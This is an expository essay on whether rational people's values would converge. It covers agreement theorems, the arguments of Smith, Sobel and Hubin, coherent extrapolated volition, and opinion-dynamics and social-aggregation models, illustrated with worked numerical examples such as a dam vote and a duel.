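Aumann's theorem requires only a common prior and common knowledge of people's current beliefs, not a stream of moral evidence. In *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, Bosworth and Taylor (2020) apply it to political liberalism, the view associated with John Rawls that reasonable citizens can agree on fair rules for living together while still disagreeing about what makes a life good. Liberals often test proposed rules by imagining ideally rational citizens discussing them. Bosworth and Taylor argue that if these citizens meet the theorem's conditions when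 they discuss justice, they should also meet them when they discuss the good life, and so would agree about the good life too.

Bosworth and Taylor respond to the objection that the good life is a harder subject by arguing that a utilitarian does not have to explain utilitarianism to a religious fundamentalist. Announcing probabilities is enough, and Aaronson's theorem limits how many announcements are necessary. They also doubt that people discuss politics more honestly than ethics, since partisans have an interest in getting others to consent to policies. They defend the assumption of a common prior with Hanson's argument about the origins of priors, which does not fully establish it.

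They also consider whether a non-cognitivist can avoid the theorem's conclusion. In their view, people who express moral convictions still take them to be true, and the theorem concerns people's beliefs, correct or not. A non-cognitivist can reply that these apparent beliefs are really desires. If so, Mina and Raj have no probabilities that the theorem could require to be equal.

Bosworth and Taylor favour avoiding the agreement theorem's conclusion by appealing to indexical claims, whose content depends on who makes them. If Will tells you "I live in the United Kingdom", you should come to believe that Will lives there, not that you do. Bosworth and Taylor suggest that basic claims about the good work in the same way. When Raj says that friendship is good in itself, Mina learns something about Raj, and it would be a mistake for her to change her own view because of it. Raj and Mina could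 then have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's views, and still disagree about friendship.

Bosworth and Taylor use an example from the philosopher John Perry to show that using a name to remove the speaker from such claims loses information. A shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, trying to warn whoever has the torn bag, until he realises that he is following himself. If he had forgotten his own name, he could have known that a shopper with that name had the torn bag and still not have looked in his own trolley.

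Bosworth and Taylor treat claims about the good as indexical because justifications for them end in the same way as justifications for indexical claims. Recessions are bad because they cause unemployment, and unemployment is bad because it makes people dissatisfied with their lives. If someone keeps asking why, eventually the only answer left is that dissatisfaction just is bad. Likewise, if someone keeps asking how you know that you are the person speaking, eventually you can only answer that you just know. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, including chains in logic and arithmetic that don't refer to the speaker. Some basic claims about value could be equally independent of the speaker. Bosworth and Taylor also admit that few people regard their own values as indexical. A Christian will usually think that a Muslim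 is mistaken, not merely speaking from a different point of view.

Moral experience may also be hard to share. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that if someone faithfully reports hearing the voice of God, the listener has the same evidence as the speaker and can judge it equally well. Bosworth and Taylor instead compare basic values to what Mary learns in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has lived all her life in a black and white room and knows every physical fact about colour, but she seems to learn something new when she first sees red. If friendship is like that, Raj's reports cannot give Mina the evidence he has from experience, so the two lack the shared stream of evidence that a merging theorem requires.

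If values are indexical, ideal citizens would still agree on whether unemployment causes pain, and therefore on whether unemployment is bad if pain is. But agreeing on the facts need not bring their final values closer together. Bosworth and Taylor describe a reader of John Stuart Mill who values autonomy because she believes it always makes people happier. When she learns that it doesn't, she may decide to value autonomy for its own sake, alongside happiness. They see nothing irrational in this. She has then adopted a new final value in response to the evidence, and someone else could respond to the same evidence by no longer valuing autonomy.

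### Agreeing about what Ann values

Taylor and Bosworth (2020) argue in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically* that ideal citizens would agree on policy while keeping different values. They would give their own values no extra weight in public decisions merely because they were their own. A libertarian and a socialist could then agree on how much redistribution would be a fair compromise between everyone's values, although each would still think a different amount morally best. To agree, they would need accurate beliefs about what everyone values, but they would not need to share those values.

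Beliefs about what other people value are ordinary factual beliefs, and the merging theorems can apply to them. In the dam example, Ann counts the loss of the valley as 3. Suppose Ben at first thinks she counts it as 9. If he watches her vote on many dams where the chance of a flood varies, he will notice that she votes to build whenever the chance is above 0.3 and correct his estimate to 3. They then agree about what the valley is worth to Ann, but Ben himself still counts its loss as 12.

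If Ben cares about Ann, what he has learned can change his vote. Suppose the flood is certain and Ben measures both their gains and losses on the same scale, but gives Ann's half the weight of his own. By his own standards, building the dam is then worth 10 − 12 = −2.

| What Ben believes about Ann | Worth of the dam to Ann | Worth of the dam to Ben, counting half of hers | Ben's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
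| She counts the valley as 9 | 10 − 9 = 1 | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | refuse |
| She counts the valley as 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | −2 + 3.5 = 1.5 | build |

After learning what Ann values, Ben votes with her. He minds losing the valley just as much as before, and he cares about Ann just as much. His earlier vote expressed an instrumental preference that rested on a mistaken belief about her, and he would vote against the dam again if she moved away.

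## Philosophical arguments that rational desires would converge

Learning what Ann values changed Ben's vote but not his final values. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith made the much stronger claim that if people became fully rational, they would all come to have the same desires about what to do in any given situation, whatever they had wanted before.

If Smith was right, reasoning does for values what shared evidence does for beliefs in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Any such claim raises the questions of what plays the part of the shared evidence and what ensures that people's starting points don't exclude each other. Blackwell and Dubins had to assume absolute continuity to ensure the latter, but Smith allowed people to start from any desires at all.

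### What full rationality requires

Smith adapted his account from the philosopher Bernard Williams. As Sobel describes it in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999), fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding means to one's ends, imagining the options vividly, and making vague aims definite, for example by deciding what would count as an entertaining evening. Smith added that depression or apathy must not distort deliberation. He also thought people should try to make their desires more coherent and unified.

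Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, gives an example of how trying to justify desires might make them converge. Two people want their friends to flourish but don't care whether strangers do. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that would justify this, find none they are willing to defend, and come to want everyone to flourish.

These requirements for being rational don't include wanting any particular thing. Hubin points out that anyone could "prove" convergence by defining people who don't mind suffering as irrational, but that this would be trivial.

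In Smith's account, moral argument plays the role of shared evidence. As people argue, they give up claims about what is desirable that turn out to be unsupported. Their desires then follow their beliefs, because it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable and not desire it. This resembles the desire-as-belief thesis.

Smith thought that if the desires of fully rational people did not converge, nobody would have a reason to do anything, in the sense of a consideration that justifies an act. Two people who argue about whether there is a reason to build a dam seem to be discussing the same question. Without convergence, he thought, each would be talking only about reasons relative to themselves. Those reasons would depend on whatever desires each person happened to start with, which he considered arbitrary.

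The convergence Smith needed had to include every possible rational being, not only actual people. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines that everyone alive wants only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible. They would all agree, but only because they happened to start with the same desire.

### What would count as convergence

Some differences in desire look harmless. Smith preferred beer to wine and did not expect rationality to change the minds of people who prefer wine. He treated such preferences as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that anyone who likes wine has a reason to go to a good wine bar.

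This works for tastes but not for what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called ideals. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. He opposed cruelty and wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. Sobel concludes that fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then have the same ideals, including personal ones. For example, someone might want to dress fashionably even if she stopped caring about fashion, without thinking others are irrational for not sharing this ideal.

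Sobel also points out that Smith meant agreement between desires as each person would express them in the first person. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves agree in this sense, but their final values conflict because they rank the two ways of sharing the cake in opposite orders. If fully rational people all turned out to be selfish, they would satisfy Smith's condition and still have conflicting final values.

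### Sobel's objections

Sobel argues that people can have reasons without convergence. Two people discussing whether Ann has a reason to vote for the dam can both be asking what Ann would want if she deliberated properly. That question has the same answer whoever asks it, just as the question of how red wine affects her body does. And someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate, even if other rational people prefer vanilla. On Smith's view, if rational desires failed to converge, nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

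If Sobel is right, the fact that people have reasons is no evidence that their rational desires would converge, as it would be if reasons required convergence. Convergence then needs independent support.

Smith looked for that support in history, where people had overcome entrenched disagreements partly by arguing. He thought moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people gradually discover moral truths that are far from obvious.

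Sobel replies that history would support Smith only if it contained cases where people from radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Much past agreement arose in other ways, and some arguments succeeded because potential objectors were in no position to object or because everyone had received a similar moral education. Smith also shared Derek Parfit's view that belief in God had held back moral reasoning. But much past moral agreement rested on religious authority, so by Smith's own standards it is poor evidence of what better reasoners would think.

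Forethought suggests other explanations for the recent spread of liberal values. These values may have spread because they help industrial economies grow, because countries adopt them to make trade easier and war less likely, or because of historical accidents, such as where the Industrial Revolution began. None of these explanations is a reason to expect ideal reasoners to agree.

### Coherent and opposed

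An example shows how little coherence requires. Clara and Dirk must choose a treatment for 100 sick villagers. The standard treatment is certain to cure 40 of them, and a new one will cure either everyone or nobody. Each cure is worth 1 to Clara, who wants people to be well, and −1 to Dirk, who wants them to be ill.

| | Worth to Clara | Worth to Dirk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 40 | −40 |
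| New treatment, if its chance of success is 0.5 | 50 | −50 |
| New treatment, if its chance of success is 0.3 | 30 | −30 |

At first they both put the chance of success at 0.5, so Clara chooses the new treatment and Dirk the standard one. Then they read a trial that lowers their estimate to 0.3, and both change their minds. They agree about every fact and respond perfectly to the evidence, but still make opposite choices.

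The same construction works for any values. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by −1 reverses their ranking of acts, and the reversed ranking satisfies Savage's axioms if the original does. For example, if the original ranking contains no cycles, neither does its reverse.

Smith required more than Savage did, but Dirk seems to meet Smith's additional requirements too. His desire is general, since he wants everyone to be ill, and his desires are unified, since they all follow from a single principle. When he vividly imagines people suffering, he is pleased, and he acts accordingly.

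Hubin uses a similar pair of people, one of whom wants others to flourish while the other wants them to suffer and die. He sees no reason to think they would ever agree, however long they deliberated. He accepts that there may be no such people, or that any who do exist may have other desires that an argument could appeal to. But any convergence would then be due to a lucky fact about human nature, not rationality.

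Full information does not help much either. Hubin accepts that learning facts can change even what people want for its own sake. A man who loves dangerous sports might lose his desire for danger when he learns that he is frightening his family, because he cares more about them. But this change depends on his concern for his family. If Dirk learned that his climbing frightened people, he would have a new reason to climb.

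Deliberation might even increase disagreement. Hubin imagines two people who disagree slightly about how steeply taxes should rise with income. As they learn more and make their views more systematic, one might become a radical egalitarian and the other a supporter of laissez-faire.

Hubin also argues that the same desires could be made coherent in several equally good ways. Suppose someone wants to eat strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Hubin doubts that anything is wrong with these desires. But if they did have to be made more coherent, one person might end up wanting all three berries and neither citrus fruit, while another might end up wanting all five fruits. Each would have changed two of the five desires. So two people could start with identical desires, learn the same facts, make no mistakes and still end up wanting different things. Under Bayes'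 rule, by contrast, the same prior and the same evidence always lead to the same posterior.

### Smith's new argument

Smith now agrees that his original argument failed, and calls it a dead end. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Each starts from their most confident moral convictions, considers the other's convictions, finds satisfying reasons to reject them, and arrives at a coherent view. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges acts by principles that people could justify to one another.

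If one of them is right, the other must have started from bad premises. But Smith can't identify the bad premises without already knowing what is desirable, which is what the convergence of ideal reasoners was meant to determine. In 1994 he tried to exclude reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now says he never showed how to identify these faults without assuming the answer. Like Ines and Omar, who read the same drug studies, Shinger and Shcanlon consider the same arguments but disagree about how much each one proves.

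Smith's new argument begins with what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A good parasite, for example, is one that feeds well off its host, whether or not we approve of parasites. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. He argues that an ideal agent would reliably do what it has most reason to do, rather than succeed by luck.

This reliability is at risk because the agent might later want something different and undo its earlier work, or other agents might get in its way. These risks would be lower if all agents wanted to help everyone be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone doing so harmlessly. Smith concludes that these two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal, so all possible ideal agents have them.

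Smith's argument has no counterpart to a stream of evidence, because he thinks we can discover what ideal agents want by reflecting on what agency is. People's starting points do not matter to the argument either, since an agent with different desires falls short of the standard for an ideal agent. Dirk is therefore not a counterexample, because someone who wants everyone to be ill is not an ideal agent.

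The convergence is also more limited than before. Beyond the desires to help and not to interfere, ideal agents can want very different things, and Smith now thinks it was a mistake to demand more convergence. Ben's love of the valley could be one of these optional desires. Smith also accepts that his argument leaves the weights of the reasons extremely vague, and suggests that social rules or further philosophy could make them more precise. Two ideal agents might therefore share the desires to help and not to interfere, but still disagree about whether Ben may block a dam that would protect his neighbours.

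The new argument succeeds only if an agent is defective for lacking a desire that mainly protects others. Clara is safer if Dirk desires not to interfere with her, but Dirk isn't obviously a worse agent if he lacks that desire. A thief is also safer if nobody else steals, and could go on stealing himself. Smith answers that ideal agents live among other ideal agents and must all meet the same standard. Someone who judged agents one at a time could reject this, and might rank a tyrant who always gets his way very highly. Smith would reply that the tyrant's success is fragile, since he would fail if he lost his power. This reply is reasonable for most tyrants but seems weaker for one whose power is very secure. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

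Values would converge only if people also cared about meeting the standard. Dirk could accept that he is not an ideal agent and still not want to become one. Smith thinks that people with self-control can make themselves do what they believe they have most reason to do. But if Dirk merely forced himself to leave the villagers alone, he would change his behaviour without changing his final values.

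### Acting where wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed basing a future AI system's goal on what humanity would want under better conditions, without claiming that all rational beings would agree. The article *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes his definition, which describes what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had grown up together for longer. The system would act "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere".

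Coherent extrapolated volition assumes that people's extrapolated wishes would agree on something, but not on everything. In a comment quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that even one person's extrapolated wishes need not be coherent. The AI system should act only on the coherent parts, and keep acceptable options open where reflection could lead to different results.

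In the dam example, Ann and Ben would both most like to keep the valley and avoid the flood. A system that followed this rule could look for a flood barrier that left the valley dry, but the rule would not authorize it to choose between the dam and the valley. For Clara and Dirk, the system would have nothing to act on, because every change that one welcomes is worse for the other.

Knowledge corresponds to shared evidence here. So does growing up together, but that could change people's values without giving them any evidence about what is good. The proposal also starts from human beings, who already have a lot in common, so an imaginary sadist like Dirk is a weaker objection to this claim than to Smith's. Hubin, however, is pessimistic about convergence even among humans.

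### Widespread, accurate and motivational convergence

In an essay for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider a more demanding test, whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to correctly understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence.

The motivation has to be a desire to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be something one now finds strange. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best, but would carry on if she learned that something else was better, does not have this desire. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people do. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer see why your partner's interests should matter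 more to you than a stranger's.

Forethought's essay also compares moral reflection to a random walk. Two people who start from the same place and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. A footnote describes a model in which each person's path is random and independent of everyone else's. The expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes them, on average, ten times as far apart.

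This model assumes that the walkers' steps are independent, which amounts to assuming that there is nothing like shared evidence. If people respond to the same arguments, their steps will not be independent. Suppose that at every step, besides moving randomly, both walkers also cover a tenth of the distance to the same landmark. The expected distance between them then levels off at a value that doesn't depend on where they started. So the important question is whether ethics has such a landmark.

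Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if there are objective moral truths, but still far from certain, because the truth may strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their interests. If not, people may learn the truth and ignore it.

If there are no such truths, people would converge only from extremely similar starting points. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would have to agree about which experiences are best, including experiences that nobody has had yet. They would also have to reflect in similar ways, for example by giving the same weight to intuitions relative to simple theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore doubt the popular view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. They think it more likely that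 there would be almost no convergence or that many kinds of beings would converge.

This conclusion depends partly on their view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Rough agreement could be enough for more modest purposes, such as deciding whether to build a dam.

They call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence unlikely, but give no probability for it. They place more hope in trade and compromise between people whose values still differ. The essay's numerical estimates concern how good the future will be. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Because of the essay's arguments, he raised this to nearly 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent.

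### The best reply for defenders of convergence

Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflection, they would expect to want other people to get what those people want. Such concern could make final values converge. If Ann and Ben measured their gains on the same scale and each cared about the other's as much as their own, both would value the dam at 7 − 2 = 5 and vote for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would end up this way, because long reflection could make them almost unrecognisable to each other. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be a best friend forever. People who didn't already care about others would also need some reason to start.

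A stronger reply is that coherence doesn't make beliefs converge either. Paula was certain that a coin was fair, and Quinn was certain that it favoured heads. Both were coherent, and they would have disagreed forever, but nobody would conclude from this that there was no fact about the coin. Defenders of convergence can say that rational desire, like rational belief, requires more than coherence, and that Dirk doesn't meet some further requirement.

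But if Quinn is wrong about the coin, his forecasts will go wrong, and someone who bets against him can win money from him. Dirk, however, forecasts everything as well as Clara does, and no result of any treatment would count against his desires, so defenders of convergence need something else that would.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the arguments for the correct moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or that the value of an experience might be apparent to whoever has it. On the second view, anyone who has been in severe pain has evidence that pain is bad. Dirk has presumably been in pain. If he has not ruled out that suffering is bad, and sees that other people's pain is like his own, he could come to believe that their illness is bad too. His values would then no longer be coherent by Smith's standards, because he would want something he believed to be bad.

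## Models in which preferences meet through influence or aggregation

Clara and Dirk agreed on every fact about the villagers and still wanted opposite things. But people also change each other's wants without offering evidence, as when friends come to like the same music or children pick up their parents' ambitions. People who keep their different values can also combine them into a single ranking for the group to act on. Models of both processes produce a common preference.

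### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of influence in 1974. Everyone states a position as a number and then replaces it with a weighted average of all the positions, including their own. They do the same with the new positions, and so on. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, sets out the rule for probabilities and notes that it applies to utilities too. In symbols,

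xᵢ(k) = Σ wᵢⱼ × xⱼ(k − 1)

Here xᵢ(k) is person i's position after k rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ann starts at 0 and Ben at 1. Ann gives her own position a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives Ann's position 0.4 and his own 0.6.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
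| 2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.312 | 0.376 | 0.064 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each round multiplies the gap between Ann and Ben by 0.4. Two thirds of Ann's position plus one third of Ben's is 1/3 at the start, 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/3 after the first round, and 1/3 after every later round. Because this sum stays the same as the gap shrinks, both positions approach 1/3. Ann's starting point counts twice as much as Ben's because he gives her twice the weight she gives him.

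If Ann had started at 1 and Ben at 0, they would have met at 2/3. They would also have met at 2/3 from their original positions if Ann had given Ben a weight of 0.4 and Ben had given Ann a weight of 0.2.

In the dam example, Ann counts the loss of the valley as 3 and Ben counts it as 12, on a scale where preventing a flood is worth 10. Both end up at 6 with the first set of weights and at 9 with the second. If the chance of a flood is 0.7, they will build the dam in the first case and refuse in the second. Their values converge in both cases, but no fact about floods or valleys affects the value they converge on.

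Bradley gives a general condition for a group to reach consensus. Roughly, someone must give their own view some weight, and everyone else must listen to that person, directly or through a chain of other people. The condition fails if two people each ignore everyone else, because neither ever moves, or if two people each adopt the other's position completely, because they swap positions forever. If Ann alone ignores everyone else, and everyone else listens to her at least indirectly, the group ends up at her starting position. The condition is only about who listens to whom, so a group can satisfy it whether or not anyone in it is right.

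### Attachment to one's first view

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later changed DeGroot's model so that people stay partly attached to the position they started from:

new position = (1 − a) × weighted average + a × starting position

If a is one half, Ann settles at 0.125 and Ben at 0.75, even though they go on listening to each other. The weighted average of these two positions is 0.25 for Ann, and halfway between that and her starting position of 0 is 0.125. For Ben the average is 0.5, and halfway between that and his starting position of 1 is 0.75.

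Even a weak attachment, with a at 0.1, leaves about 16 per cent of the original gap in place permanently. DeGroot's complete agreement therefore depends on people having no lasting attachment to what they first wanted. That is a strong assumption about Ben's love of the valley, which he may think he ought to keep, though it may be reasonable for a guess about the weather.

### Learning from what others do

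DeGroot simply assumed that people average. Kemp, Hongler and Gallay (2023), in *Stochastic Pairwise Preference Convergence in Bayesian Agents*, derive a similar process from Bayesian learning. Two agents observe each other's behaviour but cannot coordinate in advance. An agent's preference is defined as the average of its behaviour. Each agent starts by assuming that the other behaves as it does itself, updates that estimate by Bayes' rule, and adjusts its own preference to match. If behaviour does not vary randomly, the gap after time t is

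gap = initial gap × αβ / ((α + t)(β + t))

The numbers α and β are the agents' learning times, which measure how strongly each resists new evidence. If they are equal, the agents meet halfway. Otherwise, the slower learner moves less. Suppose the agents start at 0 and 1, with learning times of 20 and 5. By time 20 the gap has fallen to a tenth, and the agents eventually meet at about 0.28.

When behaviour varies randomly, the two preferences still meet, but where they meet depends partly on chance, so two identical pairs of agents can end up with different common preferences. The possible meeting points are more spread out when behaviour is more erratic, and closer together when the agents learn slowly.

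Bayes' rule explains how each agent learns what the other tends to do, but not why either should want to do the same. Kemp and colleagues assume that the agents are motivated to align, and without that assumption the agents' preferences need not converge. Ben, for example, learned from Ann's votes that she counts the valley as 3, but he still counted it as 12.

The motive to align may also mean that the agents' final values never change. Two people who keep bumping into each other on a narrow path may both come to prefer the left side. If all they wanted was to avoid collisions, they had the same final values from the start, and their preference for the left is instrumental.

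### Learning from what others want

Bradley distinguishes three ways another person's preferences can give you a reason to change your own. Suppose Alice tells Bob how she ranks some restaurants. Bob might adopt her ranking because he wants to take her somewhere she will like. He might know that she cares only about price, and infer which restaurants are cheap. Or he might adopt her ranking because he thinks she has excellent taste.

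In the first two cases, Bob learns a fact about Alice or about prices, and only his instrumental preferences change. The third could change what he wants for its own sake. But he would then be treating Alice as an authority on what is worth wanting, which makes sense only if there is something to be right about, and Aumann denied that there is when it comes to tastes.

The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, who developed DeGroot's model independently, claimed that repeated averaging is the only rational way to combine different probabilities. Bradley argues that it conflicts with Bayes' rule. In a version of one of his examples, one person has checked that the north road is open, and another has checked that the south road is open. Each gives the other road a 0.3 chance of being open, so each gives a probability of 0.3 to both being open. Any weighted average of their probabilities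 is also 0.3. But if each knows that the other has checked a road, they can infer from each other's reports that both roads are open, and should become certain of it.

Averaging also ignores whether people's opinions rest on the same evidence. Two scientists who ran separate experiments and both consider a hypothesis highly probable should persuade you more than two who ran one experiment together. If you think someone is systematically biased, you may also have reason to move away from their view, which would require giving it a negative weight.

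Bradley concludes that Bayesian principles do not require repeated averaging. He adds that people who update on each other's testimony are not, in general, guaranteed to agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis assumed a common prior, which let them prove that the conversations in their model end in agreement.

### Repeated self-revision

People can also change their values by thinking alone. Let x be the weight someone gives to strangers' interests, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as their own. Suppose that a year of reflection changes x to T(x), according to some rule T. The rule is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for every x and y,

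|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ c × |x − y|

Each step shrinks every difference by at least a fixed proportion. If c is 0.9, the distance between two people who follow the rule will be at most 35 per cent of its starting value after ten years, and at most 12 per cent after twenty.

A contraction leads everyone to a single endpoint. The inequality also applies to one person's positions in successive years, so each year's change is at most c times the previous year's, and the person's position converges. Two people can't converge to different positions, because applying the contraction again would have to bring those positions closer together while leaving both unchanged.

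Now compare two rules. The first moves a person a tenth of the way towards 0.5 each year and is a contraction. The second is

T(x) = x + 0.5x(1 − x)(x − 0.5)

The last factor is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, so this rule pushes people away from the middle.

| Years | First rule, from 0.4 | First rule, from 0.6 | Second rule, from 0.4 | Second rule, from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
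| 1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Both endpoints of the second rule are stable. Someone who has reached 0 and wavers slightly will return to 0 on further reflection, and the same is true at 1. Hubin's two people, who disagreed slightly about taxes and moved to opposite extremes as they reflected, could have been following a rule like this.

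Each of them may approve of every step. The person who moved from 0.4 to 0.39 can think that they used to care slightly too much about strangers, and the person who moved from 0.6 to 0.61 can think that they used to care too little. Each endorses a step by comparing their new view with their earlier one, but whether a rule is a contraction depends on how it changes the difference between two people. So a person can reflect for any length of time without regretting a step and still not reach the values that someone else would reach.

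A contraction guarantees a single endpoint, but it is not necessary, because a rule can push some people apart for a while and still bring everyone together later. People must also follow the same rule, or rules with the same endpoint. If each year Ann moves a tenth of the way towards 0.3 and Ben a tenth of the way towards 0.7, both are following contractions, but they will not converge. Anyone who expects reflection to bring people together therefore has to explain why it should pull them all towards the same endpoint.

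### Adding up utilities

People can act together without changing what they want. Harsanyi, who held that the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, proved a theorem about this in 1955. It concerns a planner who ranks lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, on behalf of a group. The planner and all the members maximise expected utility. The planner also follows the Pareto principle, which requires them to prefer one lottery to another whenever everyone in the group does. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, write the conclusion as

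planner's utility = b + Σ cᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is person i's utility, b is a constant and none of the weights cᵢ is negative.

Lena and Marc's lame horse shows how this works. On a scale from 0 for a dead horse to 10 for a healthy one, Lena gives the lame horse 6, Marc gives it 9, and the planner gives it v. If the chance of a cure is above 0.9, both owners want the operation and the planner must agree, so v can't be more than 9. If the chance is below 0.6, neither owner wants it, so v can't be less than 6. Any number from 6 to 9 is a weighted average of 6 and 9, as the theorem requires. In general, if the planner's utility were not a weighted sum, there would be two lotteries that everyone ranked one way and the planner ranked the other. The proof uses a separating flat surface, like the proof about bets and common priors.

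The theorem also extends to people who are undecided. Suppose Marc can't decide whether to rate a lame horse 7 or 9. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents such a person by several utility functions. It gives a condition under which the planner must form a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions, so the planner may be undecided too.

Lena still gives the lame horse 6 and Marc still gives it 9, whatever the planner decides. Bradley calls this kind of consensus derivative. People accept the result because they accept the method that produced it, without having to adopt the group's judgement.

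### Unanimity that rests on conflicting beliefs

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities, but the Pareto principle causes trouble when people disagree about probabilities as well as values. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) adds numbers to an example from Gilboa, Samet and the economist David Schmeidler, in which two gentlemen must decide whether to fight a duel. Not fighting is worth 0 to both.

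| | Utility if the first wins | Utility if the second wins | Probability that the first wins | Worth of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

Two people want to fight a duel because each expects to win. A planner who averages their utilities and their probabilities would stop the duel, against the wishes of both.

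Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. He imagines a poor country considering a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens expect the bridge to sweep away the old way of life, which they would welcome. Others treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge. Mongin argues that a planner should have reasons for a decision and must get them from the citizens, whose reasons here conflict. He concludes that the unanimous vote doesn't settle the matter, not that the planner should reject the bridge.

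In 1995 Mongin had proved that no compromise can satisfy the Pareto principle in general when people's probabilities and utilities both differ. Suppose one person thinks that an event E will probably happen and likes prize c better than prize d. Another thinks that E probably won't happen and likes d better. Both prefer a bet that pays c if E happens and d otherwise to the reverse bet. For a planner with probability P and utility u, the advantage of the first bet over the reverse is

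(2P(E) − 1) × (u(c) − u(d))

This is positive only if the planner agrees with the first person about both E and the prizes, or with the second person about both. A planner who is neutral on either question is indifferent between the bets and so violates the principle.

Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms such pairs of bets exist whenever two people's probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Under some technical conditions, a planner who respects every unanimous strict preference must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. A stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, leads to a contradiction.

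The difficulty remains when people are unsure of their own probabilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people who regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others. If no distribution is among the most plausible for everyone, a planner who follows the standard Pareto principle must ignore at least one person's preferences.

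In 2004 Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler restricted the principle to choices that depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, so it would no longer oblige the planner to allow the duel. Under the restricted principle, the planner's utilities must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's probabilities must be a weighted average of people's probabilities.

But people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. One ball in ten is white, and both happen to draw white. Each then gives a probability of only 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A planner who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the total is even. The two people would work this out too if they heard each other's answers, and Mongin notes the connection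 with Aumann's theorem.

Averaging probabilities also conflicts with Bayes' rule, because the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the updating. In the duel, the second gentleman might win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. If everyone learns that he has no better weapon, the duel is worth 0.08 when the planner averages the old probabilities and then updates, but −0.19 when the gentlemen update first and the planner then averages. Dietrich avoids this by using geometric averages, which multiply people's probabilities instead of adding them. He proves that the planner must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities geometrically if the group's preferences are to follow Bayes' rule, vary continuously and respect unanimity at least when everyone's beliefs are identical.

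### Agreements that survive the evidence

Evidence might also separate spurious agreements from genuine ones. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, considers people who have different beliefs about a process that unfolds over time and who update by Bayes' rule as they watch it. His version of the Pareto principle applies only to preferences that remain stable in the long run. He proves that the planner must then be a utilitarian, who adds up people's utilities. The planner's beliefs need only be weakly compatible with those of the people.

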